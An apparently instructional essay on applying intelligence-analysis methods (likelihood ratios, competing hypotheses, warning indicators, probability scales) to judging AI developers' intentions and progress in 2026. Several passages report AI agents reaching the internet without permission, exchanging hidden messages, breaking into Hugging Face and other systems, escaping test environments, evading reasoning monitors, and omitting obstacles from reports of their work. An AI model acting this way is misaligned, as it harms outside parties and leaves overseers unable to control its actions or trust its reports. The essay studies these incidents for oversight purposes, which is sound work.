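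OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, because it had a finished product to sell. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Those are commercial problems as well as safety problems, since businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions and reports its work poorly, so a company with no interest in safety might also have delayed the model.

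The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, which says that the new model did about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. An analyst can conclude that OpenAI will hold back a model it finds unsatisfactory, but that unwelcome test results don't necessarily stop a release.

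Anthropic's November delay is unusual because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. That makes b smaller and the signal potentially more informative, but c may be small too. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thought that was a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research would matter more. His group's model suggests that if the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer pause, and his figures come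 from a model with wide uncertainty. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so they bind the company very little.

Both companies now say they would find it easier to slow down together. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its pause weakened its competitive position, and that it must make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general stop "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Common rules could burden smaller competitors, so neither company's support for them proves it is cautious.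 Still, their statements give the assessor a reason to ask separately whether a developer would stop if its rivals did and whether it would stop if they didn't.

To take the harder of those questions, suppose that before the summer's pauses an assessor had put a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, on OpenAI accepting a six-month halt while a close rival carried on. A company willing to do that would almost certainly have paused for two weeks in August, say with 95 percent probability. A company unwilling to do it might well have paused too, given the publicity, say with 65 percent probability. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, which should raise her estimate from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

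On this evidence, an assessor in December 2026 could defend two key judgements about OpenAI and Anthropic:

- If either company finds a serious fault in a frontier model and expects to fix it within a month, there is about an 85 percent chance that it will pause the affected work. Confidence is moderate, because both companies have done this recently.
- If a fix would take more than six months and a close rival carried on, there is about a 15 percent chance that the company would hold back for that long. Confidence is low, because neither has publicly faced the choice.

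Other assessors may prefer different numbers, but they should keep the gap between the two judgements. A government would be confusing the two judgements if it took the 2026 pauses as proof that the companies would stop when it mattered.

### Keeping a record of promises

An assessor can make later judgements easier by recording each promise when a developer makes it, along with what would count as keeping it. Wang, Huang and colleagues did something similar in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average company got about half the available points. A low score could mean that a company had broken its promises or only that it had published little, and a tracker should record these two cases separately.

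Companies tend to do something close to what they promised, so the exact wording of a promise matters. On September 12, 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that give them access based on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the pledge, and noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention it.

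| Promise | What happened | Entry in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI, April 2025: halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Partial pauses in August 2026; Astra on sale from September 3 | Kept, by OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, September 2026: evaluators with employee-level access | Four evaluators with narrower access from November | Partly kept |
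| Anthropic, November 2026: no pretraining of the next model before January | Not yet due | Open |

The record can also give the assessor a base rate for how often a developer's promises last a year. Four entries are far too few for this, but a few dozen would be enough.

### Conduct that nobody intended

No manager at OpenAI ordered the Hugging Face break-in, so it was not company policy. KTVU lists similar incidents in 2026 involving models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, several of which happened during tests of hacking ability. These incidents belong under unintended harm in the repaired version of Singer's formula.

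However, what the managers do afterwards is evidence about their intentions. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them on its website. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. This suggests that Google was less willing to volunteer bad news, though one case is weak evidence, and the company may already have been preparing a report.

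Repeated escapes can also reveal more about intent than a first one. The first time a model escapes from a test environment, the developer's managers may not have known that it could. If they keep running similar models in similar conditions, an assessor can conclude that they have chosen to accept the risk. The September escape at OpenAI came weeks after the company had tightened its controls, so it is better evidence that containment is hard than that the company was indifferent. A third escape through a flaw that OpenAI had found and not fixed would be much stronger evidence of indifference.

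Foreign governments find it harder to judge what a developer intends. In late September, according to KTVU, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The evaluator Transluce said the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute them to the company. If a less friendly government had found such agents in its systems, it would have had to work out whose they were and whether anyone had sent them. It could not have relied on being told that the intrusion was an accident, because a state that had used a company's agents on purpose would say the same. Logs of the agents' instructions would help, but the developer holds them.

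### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

A developer's intentions are often hard to judge because several motives would produce the same behaviour. Chinese developers might publish their models' weights to win users from American rivals, to follow state policy, to gain prestige, or because they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. Their motives matter to an American official who wants to know whether the supply of strong open models will continue.

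The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) suits problems like this one. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists all the hypotheses and the evidence in a matrix and marks whether each item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. She discards items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they can't help her choose. She then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items, and lists future events that would change her mind.

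The matrix below uses public evidence, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued for closed models in 2024, but in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the company announced that it would open its next model. Alibaba published many models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time, closed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more about culture than commerce, and that giving was an honour that also attracted talent. In February 2025, DeepSeek paused sales of new credit for its paid service because it was short of servers.

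| Evidence | Market share | State policy | Prestige | Scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu argued for closed models in 2024 | Consistent | Inconsistent | Neutral | Neutral |
| Baidu changed its mind soon after R1 | Consistent | Neutral | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Alibaba kept its largest model closed | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Liang called open source culture and honour | Inconsistent | Neutral | Consistent | Neutral |
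| DeepSeek ran short of servers | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **1** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

The market share and prestige explanations tie, with one piece of evidence against each. The evidence against market share is something Liang said in an interview, which required no sacrifice from him, so an analyst who distrusts it would rank market share first. The chip shortage explanation fits the evidence poorly, partly because a company short of chips should have been keenest to give away its largest models, which need the most chips to serve. Chip supply also can't have changed enough in a few weeks to explain Baidu's reversal.

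Someone else could fill in these cells differently. Baidu's stance in 2024 counts against the state-policy hypothesis only if the policy was an order. If Beijing merely encouraged openness, the mark should be "neutral". The hypotheses also overlap, although ACH assumes only one is true. DeepSeek may care about prestige and Alibaba about selling cloud services, and both may care about chips.

It is more useful for the official to ask what would make developers stop releasing open weights. A developer seeking market share may close its models once customers will pay for them, and one short of chips may do so when it has enough. If developers release weights because of state policy, they could all stop at once. The state could end the practice even if it didn't start it, because it has influence over developers. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek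 to train on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical failures then delayed its next model. A company that accepts that sort of setback would probably also keep its weights private if officials asked. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of the same month endorsed open-source AI, so for now the government and the companies seem to want the same thing. The public record supports a judgement that Beijing permits and encourages open weights, but not that it ordered them.

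### Does the method help?

Intelligence agencies adopted ACH long before anyone had tested it properly. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran one of the better experiments, with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half took a half-day course in ACH and had to use it, while the rest used whatever approach they liked.

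The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers told them how large each tribe was and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it, so that the problem had a correct answer under Bayes' theorem. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36 percent) chose the right tribe, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 percent), a negligible difference.

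Training did lead more analysts to consider how well each item distinguished between the tribes (20 of 25, against 8 of 25 without training), and many more to check whether their conclusions depended on particular assumptions. But only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most added up the evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues considered a better strategy because it wastes less information. The trained analysts were also less consistent. Only 16 of the 25 reached a conclusion that matched their own matrix, compared with all 16 untrained analysts whose work the researchers could check.

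The most worrying result concerns base rates, the sizes of the tribes. Thirteen untrained analysts used them, but only three trained ones did, probably because ACH has no step for them. The published figures show how much this mattered:

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
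| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column is proportional to how well the evidence fits each tribe. The evidence fits the Acanda and the Conda about equally well, and the Conda are the right answer only because there are six times as many of them. An analyst who ignored the population figures had no sound way to choose between the two.

Other studies are no more encouraging. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the ACH group gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities, but it reports the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested 227 people on evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and found no advantage for ACH. An older study of 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation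 bias only in those with no experience of analysis.

Defenders of ACH could object that the tribe problem was too tidy, because real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves and the method might help most with that. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. Their reply is reasonable, but all participants were given the four hypotheses, so the experiment couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. It also didn't test groups, in which a matrix might help colleagues find the exact cell on which they disagree.

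An assessor can keep the matrix for those purposes but drop the counting rule. For the Chinese developers, she would start with a base rate from companies elsewhere. Meta and the French company Mistral have also published weights while trailing the leaders, without Chinese officials or American export controls to prompt them. That makes market share and prestige more likely motives before she looks at any evidence from China. She would then give each item in the matrix a likelihood ratio. Baidu's sudden change of mind would shift the odds a good deal, while Liang's remark about honour would hardly change them.

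## Indicators and warning

Base rates and likelihood ratios help an assessor weigh evidence she already has. Warning means getting a judgement to a decision-maker early enough to act on, so she also has to decide beforehand what evidence to look for. American intelligence agencies began developing a method for this around 1948, when they feared a surprise Soviet attack. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning in the US government for three decades, wrote a classified textbook on it in the early 1970s. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is a shorter, public account of the method.

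### Working backwards from the event

The analyst imagines the feared event, such as an invasion, and lists what the other side would have to do beforehand. An army has to stock up on ammunition, move its units or put them on alert, and issue an order to attack. She then breaks each step into observable signs. The call-up of reservists alone may produce a dozen. Collectors watch for these signs, and the analyst assesses all their findings together.

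Grabo calls an item on the list an indicator, and the news that it is happening an indication. For example, "the developer stops hiring junior researchers" is an indicator when an assessor writes it down, and becomes an indication when she learns that a company has done it. The distinction helps analysts remember which developments they expect but have not yet observed.

The items on an indicator list come from logic and long precedent, from the other side's known doctrine, and from its behaviour in recent crises. Analysts refined their lists for the Soviet bloc after watching it prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. But Grabo expected little of the lists. Even a major mobilisation involves only a fraction of the items, and even good collectors see only a fraction of those. Agencies once sorted indicators by how long before an attack they should appear, but most later stopped. Some of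 the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August had moved to the border in early May.

In Grabo's experience, ticking off items had never produced a warning. Two or three facts may persuade the right person when a long list would not, so the analyst has to work out what the facts mean together. The analyst also has to reread months of old reports, because an item that looked worthless in March may make sense in June. Grabo advised filing each item by the date of the event rather than the date the news arrived. This is good advice for AI too, because facts about developers often come out late and out of order.

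Another of Grabo's rules works badly for AI companies. She thought an extraordinary military build-up was often the most important sign of intent, because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. AI developers need data centres to serve customers anyway, so a new data centre is weak evidence that its owner plans to automate research.

### Signals, noise and people who do not act

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of why analysts miss warning signs. It distinguishes signals, the clues that point to a real danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading material around them. In 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. That September, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to report roughly where in Pearl Harbor the warships lay. The request looked like an obvious clue after the attack, but Tokyo had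 also been asking consuls in other ports about ships, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which also took place. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had enough relevant evidence but far too much noise.

Noise is evidence with a likelihood ratio close to one. If Tokyo asked every consul about ships, it would have asked the consul in Honolulu even if it had no plan to attack there. The more the details of the Honolulu request differed from those of the other requests, the higher its likelihood ratio. An analyst can judge this only if she knows what the other consuls received.

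In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the worst mistakes came most often from decision-makers, less often from analysts, and seldom from those who collected the information. Leaders may doubt a warning because it contradicts their policy, or wait for proof that never comes.

Grabo's main example is China's entry into the Korean War. American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around October 26, 1950. On November 15, an interagency committee gave what Grabo considers a substantial, if imperfect, warning of a major intervention. Nobody ordered General MacArthur's forces to halt their advance, and the Chinese offensive began on November 26. Grabo's axiom is that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", and she adds that it must also lead to action.

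Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. Korea would fall somewhere in the middle, because the analysts reported a judgement but it changed nothing. Hiring more collectors would not have fixed this, since the analysts had already found the troops.

Grabo and Betts both judge analysts kindly, and Grabo was an analyst herself. She says that in a crisis a minority of analysts has often been right while the majority in every agency was wrong. But her cases are mostly crises that happened, and they largely leave out minorities who warned of wars that never came, so they can't show how often an official should believe a lone dissenter.

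### An indicator list for automated research

The method suits the question of whether a developer has automated most of its own research, because such a change would probably take months and leave traces. Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company's models first speed up its research two- or threefold by proposing experiments and writing much of the code. Early estimates for the next generation suggest a tenfold gain. The company knows the risks but fears a less careful competitor, so it hands much of the research to the new model. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to call. Somebody could observe most of these steps before the last one.

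In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss warning signs of this kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they wanted signposts tied to what AI systems can do, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, and thought many existing benchmarks measured these abilities poorly. They also expected the important abilities to arrive unevenly, so an assessor who waits for one dramatic sign may miss the change.

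The list below gives indicators for the first of those signposts. It is based on logic and on the companies' plans, which stand in for doctrine. OpenAI, for instance, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. There is no past crisis to draw on, because no developer is publicly known to have automated most of its research.

| What would happen first | What to watch | Who could see it | Other explanations |
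|---|---|---|---|
| Models write most of the code | Share of accepted code that models wrote | The public, if the company publishes it | People still choose and check the work |
| Models run whole projects | Ratings of who leads each piece of work | The public, if the company publishes them | Models do extra work that nobody did before |
| People step in less often | Interventions per task | Embedded evaluators | Staff have stopped checking |
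| Research agents use more chips | Their share of computing power | Embedded evaluators | One large, ordinary experiment |
| The company needs fewer junior researchers | Job advertisements and accounts | The public | Cost-cutting before a share sale |
| Better models arrive sooner | Release dates and test scores | The public, but late | More chips, or less delay before release |

The existing public measures cover only the first two rows, and all of them come from the companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it accepted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Research could still be far from fully automated. If writing code takes 30 percent of a researcher's time and models now do four-fifths of it instantly, she saves 24 percent of her time and gets through about 1.3 times as much work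 (1/0.76). The measure is also near its ceiling, so it can't show much about further progress.

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, so the figure is not the share that models complete without human intervention. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If they overrate Claude's contribution, the index is too high.

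The index could rise even if people handed no work over to models. For example, a company's staff might do 100 hours of research, and its models might then add 35 hours of small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Models would then lead 35 of 135 hours, or 26 percent, even though the staff do as much as before.

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI chose this goal and measured its own progress toward it. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Under the definition suggested earlier, the tasks that needed intervention would not count.

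All three measures could also mislead in the other direction. If a government promised to intervene when a developer passed 50 percent, that developer would have a reason to report 45 percent. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier is harder for the company to influence, although more chips could explain part of the speed-up. METR can no longer measure time horizons reliably for the best models, so they won't resolve the question.

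### Adding up the signs

Suppose an assessor puts a 10 percent chance on a certain developer having automated more than half of its research, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three indications arrive within a month. The company's own index passes 50 percent, which she thinks is three times as likely if the claim is true. Its chief executive says in an interview that models now do most of the research, which she gives a ratio of two. Embedded evaluators report that staff rarely step in, which she gives a ratio of four. The new odds are:

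1/9 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 24/9

That is about 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent. But the chief executive may have just been repeating the index. In that case the interview adds no new evidence, so its ratio is one and the odds are only 12 to 9, or 57 percent. If he was also describing things he had seen for himself, the probability is somewhere in between.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Suppose 60 percent of developers that had automated most of their research would cut junior hiring, compared with 20 percent of other developers. A cut then has a likelihood ratio of three, which triples the odds that a developer has automated most of its research. If the assessor is sure there has been no cut, the ratio is 40/80, which halves those odds.

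She can seldom be that sure. If she would hear about only one cut in four, she has a 15 percent chance of hearing about one when the developer has automated its research and a 5 percent chance when it hasn't. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 85/95, or about 0.9, and hardly changes her estimate. Seeing none of the listed indicators is therefore reassuring about a company with evaluators inside it, but it is very weak evidence about a secret state programme.

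### How likely is likely enough?

An assessor who waits until the feared development is more likely than not will often give warning too late. Let p be its probability, F the cost of responding to a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm from being unprepared. Waiting costs pM on average, and responding costs (1 − p)F. Responding is cheaper when

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. The assessor's estimate in the example had already reached that threshold before the first indication arrived. The formula assumes that the response would prevent all the harm from a miss. If it would prevent only half, the ratio falls to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18 percent.

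The threshold depends on what the government would do. Asking to interview a developer's research staff does little harm, so a 1 percent chance may justify it. Sabotaging a foreign data centre might start a war. If doing that by mistake (F) would be twice as bad as failing to do it when it was needed (M), the threshold is 67 percent. An assessor who counted the chief executive's interview as independent evidence would estimate 73 percent, which is above the threshold. Recognising that the interview repeated the index would lower the estimate to 57 percent, which is below it. Officials have to judge F and M for each response, and they need an honest probability estimate (p) from the analysts to decide whether to act.

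False alarms can also weaken the next warning. In May 1973, Israel partly mobilised against an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egypt and Syria massed their forces again that autumn, Israeli leaders put off full mobilisation until the morning of the attack. The first alarm therefore contributed to the disbelief in October. But the mobilisation in May may have helped to deter an attack, in which case the warning was right and only looked wrong afterwards.

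Some analysts want governments to plan for the worst. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms those forces could take. They want leaders to be ready for AI to upset their plans this decade, even if those leaders don't expect fast progress. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, argue that good defences take time to develop, so a government that waits for full evidence may have none ready. They fear that an AI disaster could set the technology back for decades, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power.

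The objection to assuming the worst is that it leads to threat inflation, in which people present a danger as larger or nearer than a disinterested analyst would. Many people gain from exaggerating the danger of AI. Companies may want their products to look powerful, and agencies may want bigger budgets. The Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise and pay for the meeting in the Capitol, campaigns for tighter limits on AI. These interests don't make the participants wrong, and some of them said that forecasts of AGI had been unreliable. Egan and colleagues also warn against policies based only on speculative fears.

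The two sides are partly arguing about different terms in the formula. The case for planning on the worst outcome rests on M, the size of the harm, which may be enormous, while threat inflation is an error in p, the probability. A government can prepare for something with a 10 percent chance without anyone claiming that the chance is 60 percent. But if an analyst raises p because M frightens her, officials will count the size of the harm twice.

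"Assume the worst" is therefore good advice for cheap preparations but bad advice for sabotage or a military strike, where acting on a false alarm could itself be catastrophic. The participants in the Capitol called the cheap preparations "no-regrets" actions, such as war games and a government capacity to test models independently. Chorev and Predd's argument is more moderate than their title, since they ask for humility and practical steps.

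### The signs before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and traces it back to mid-May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports what staff decided in June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew then |
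|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | The shared service failed, and OpenAI opened a security incident | OpenAI's security staff, whose leaders did not see why the messages mattered |
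| July 9–13 | Agents broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's | Hugging Face, which detected an intruder that it could not name |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public |

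The OpenAI team that noticed the messages in late May had an important piece of evidence, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand its significance. Grabo describes a similar problem in 1962, when one group of American analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin while another studied Latin America. The two groups did not connect odd Soviet behaviour with Cuba until very late.

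On June 27, by contrast, the warning reached people who could act on it. They traced the alert to the agents' messages and decided the test did not need to stop. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI took the shared service offline only after it failed on July 4, and resumed the evaluations on July 7. By July 8 the agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

A trigger agreed in advance might have helped. Wasil and colleagues recommended that governments set such "red lines" for emergency plans, and a company could do the same for its tests. If OpenAI had written down in April that it would halt any test in which agents reached the internet without permission, the team would have had to stop the work in late May without first agreeing on what the behaviour meant. Such a rule would also have caused some unnecessary halts.

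Outsiders could not have seen any of this at the time, but they had a general reason to worry. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens of incidents in which agents misbehaved, across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder noted soon after the break-in. Grabo would call this material for strategic warning, a judgement that an attack is probable at some point, perhaps months away. Only OpenAI had the evidence for tactical warning, which comes when the attack is already under way.

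OpenAI did not at first recognise its own agents in the public announcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI system for the whole intrusion. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether it was affected. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel stolen logins that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same event.

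The public record filled in slowly. Fortune (2026) had some dates for the attack by July 29 but was still waiting for others. OpenAI disclosed the May activity at a security conference in August, and the missed June 27 alert in its technical report on August 26. An assessor who ordered these items by when they arrived, rather than when the events happened, would have put the earliest signs last.

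Independent evidence covers only part of what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's findings that about 1,200 agents used the message system and 700 of them joined the attack. Almost all of their data came from July 7 to 13, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation. The account of May and June therefore depends on OpenAI, which had a reason to protect its reputation but still published facts that embarrassed it.

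OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. That is probably true, but a timeline makes the June 27 decision not to stop the test look easier than it was, because it includes only the alerts that turned out to matter. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms. If only one in 200 preceded a break-in, stopping the test every time would be worthwhile only if a break-in did more than about 200 times as much harm as a stoppage. A break-in at another company may well do that much more harm than losing a day or two of testing, so the decision looks doubtful even on an assumption that favors the staff.

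Investigators also had better tools than the staff on call in June. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the break-in, and later found with it that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during an earlier training run.

Hindsight also distorts memory. Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments published in 1975 that people who learn how an episode ended rate that ending as more likely, and also change their minds about which facts mattered. Grabo saw the same effect in colleagues, who believed after a crisis that they had seen it more clearly than they had. The alert of June 27 and the decision to continue are therefore better evidence than what OpenAI's staff now remember thinking that day.

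## Stating uncertainty and revising the judgement

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union or its satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recalled that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff later asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

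Kent then asked his colleagues on the board the same question. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had worked on the text together and agreed on a phrase, but they had different judgements in mind. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, so Kent wondered how often the same thing had happened before.

Sherman Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They first tried 11 phrases but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The final version had five steps between impossibility and certainty. "Probable", for example, meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 percentage points. They also wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds could not be estimated, and never to put a modifier in front of it.

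Some colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up on making the table official. Even Kent was inconsistent. He put "probably not" at 30 percent in his table, but in his note to readers he explained its synonym "unlikely" as about one chance in four.

Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent but wrote that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took that as favourable, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018).

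### The American and British scales

Both governments now have official scales. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out the American one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment set out the British one, the Probability Yardstick, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American terms | Range | British terms | Approximate range |
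|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
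| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale leaves gaps between its steps and has no term for exactly 50 percent. It also differs from the American scale in the middle of the range. A 43 percent chance that a developer has automated most of its research is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a minister would probably react differently to the two phrases.

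Either scale can also obscure a difference that would change a government's decision. Estimates of 57 percent and 73 percent are both "likely" on either scale, but officials who would sabotage a foreign data centre only above a 67 percent probability need to know which estimate they have.

### How readers take the words

Kent's experience was not unusual. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a 1960s survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, who broadly agreed on what "likely" and its equivalents meant but had no common understanding of "possible". In a later experiment described by Richards Heuer, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other phrases.

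Publishing a scale for probability words doesn't ensure that readers will interpret them as intended. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave volunteers sentences from a report by the UN's climate panel, which defines its probability phrases in a table. The volunteers placed the phrases too close to 50 percent, so they took "very likely" to mean something weaker than the scientists intended. Giving them the table helped only a little, and putting the numbers beside the words helped more. Readers evidently don't look up words they think they already know. An assessor who prefers words should therefore write "likely (55 to 80 percent)" each time rather than rely on a table at the back.

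### What rounding loses

Friedman and colleagues tested how much information is lost when forecasts are expressed in verbal categories. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. The 380 questions were the kind that intelligence analysts face, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

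The forecasters had all given numerical probabilities. The researchers sorted these into the categories of each verbal scale, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. For example, 72 percent is "likely" on the American scale, so it became 67.5 percent.

| System | Categories | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
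|---|---|---|---|
| American scale of 2015 | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal steps | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| "We assess" or "we judge" | 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of each year's participants. Their percentage losses from rounding are large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. A forecast of 1 percent for an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to 16.7 percent, the middle of the lowest of three categories, raises the error to about 0.028, or 278 times as much. The median losses are lower, at 54.7 percent with three categories and 1.7 percent on the American scale.

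For most forecasters, the American scale loses very little. But the calculation assumes that readers take each word to mean the middle of its official range. They don't, so the loss in a ministry must be larger, and most of it probably comes from misreading. The study is a much stronger argument against reports that offer only "moderate confidence" or "we assess", with no probability.

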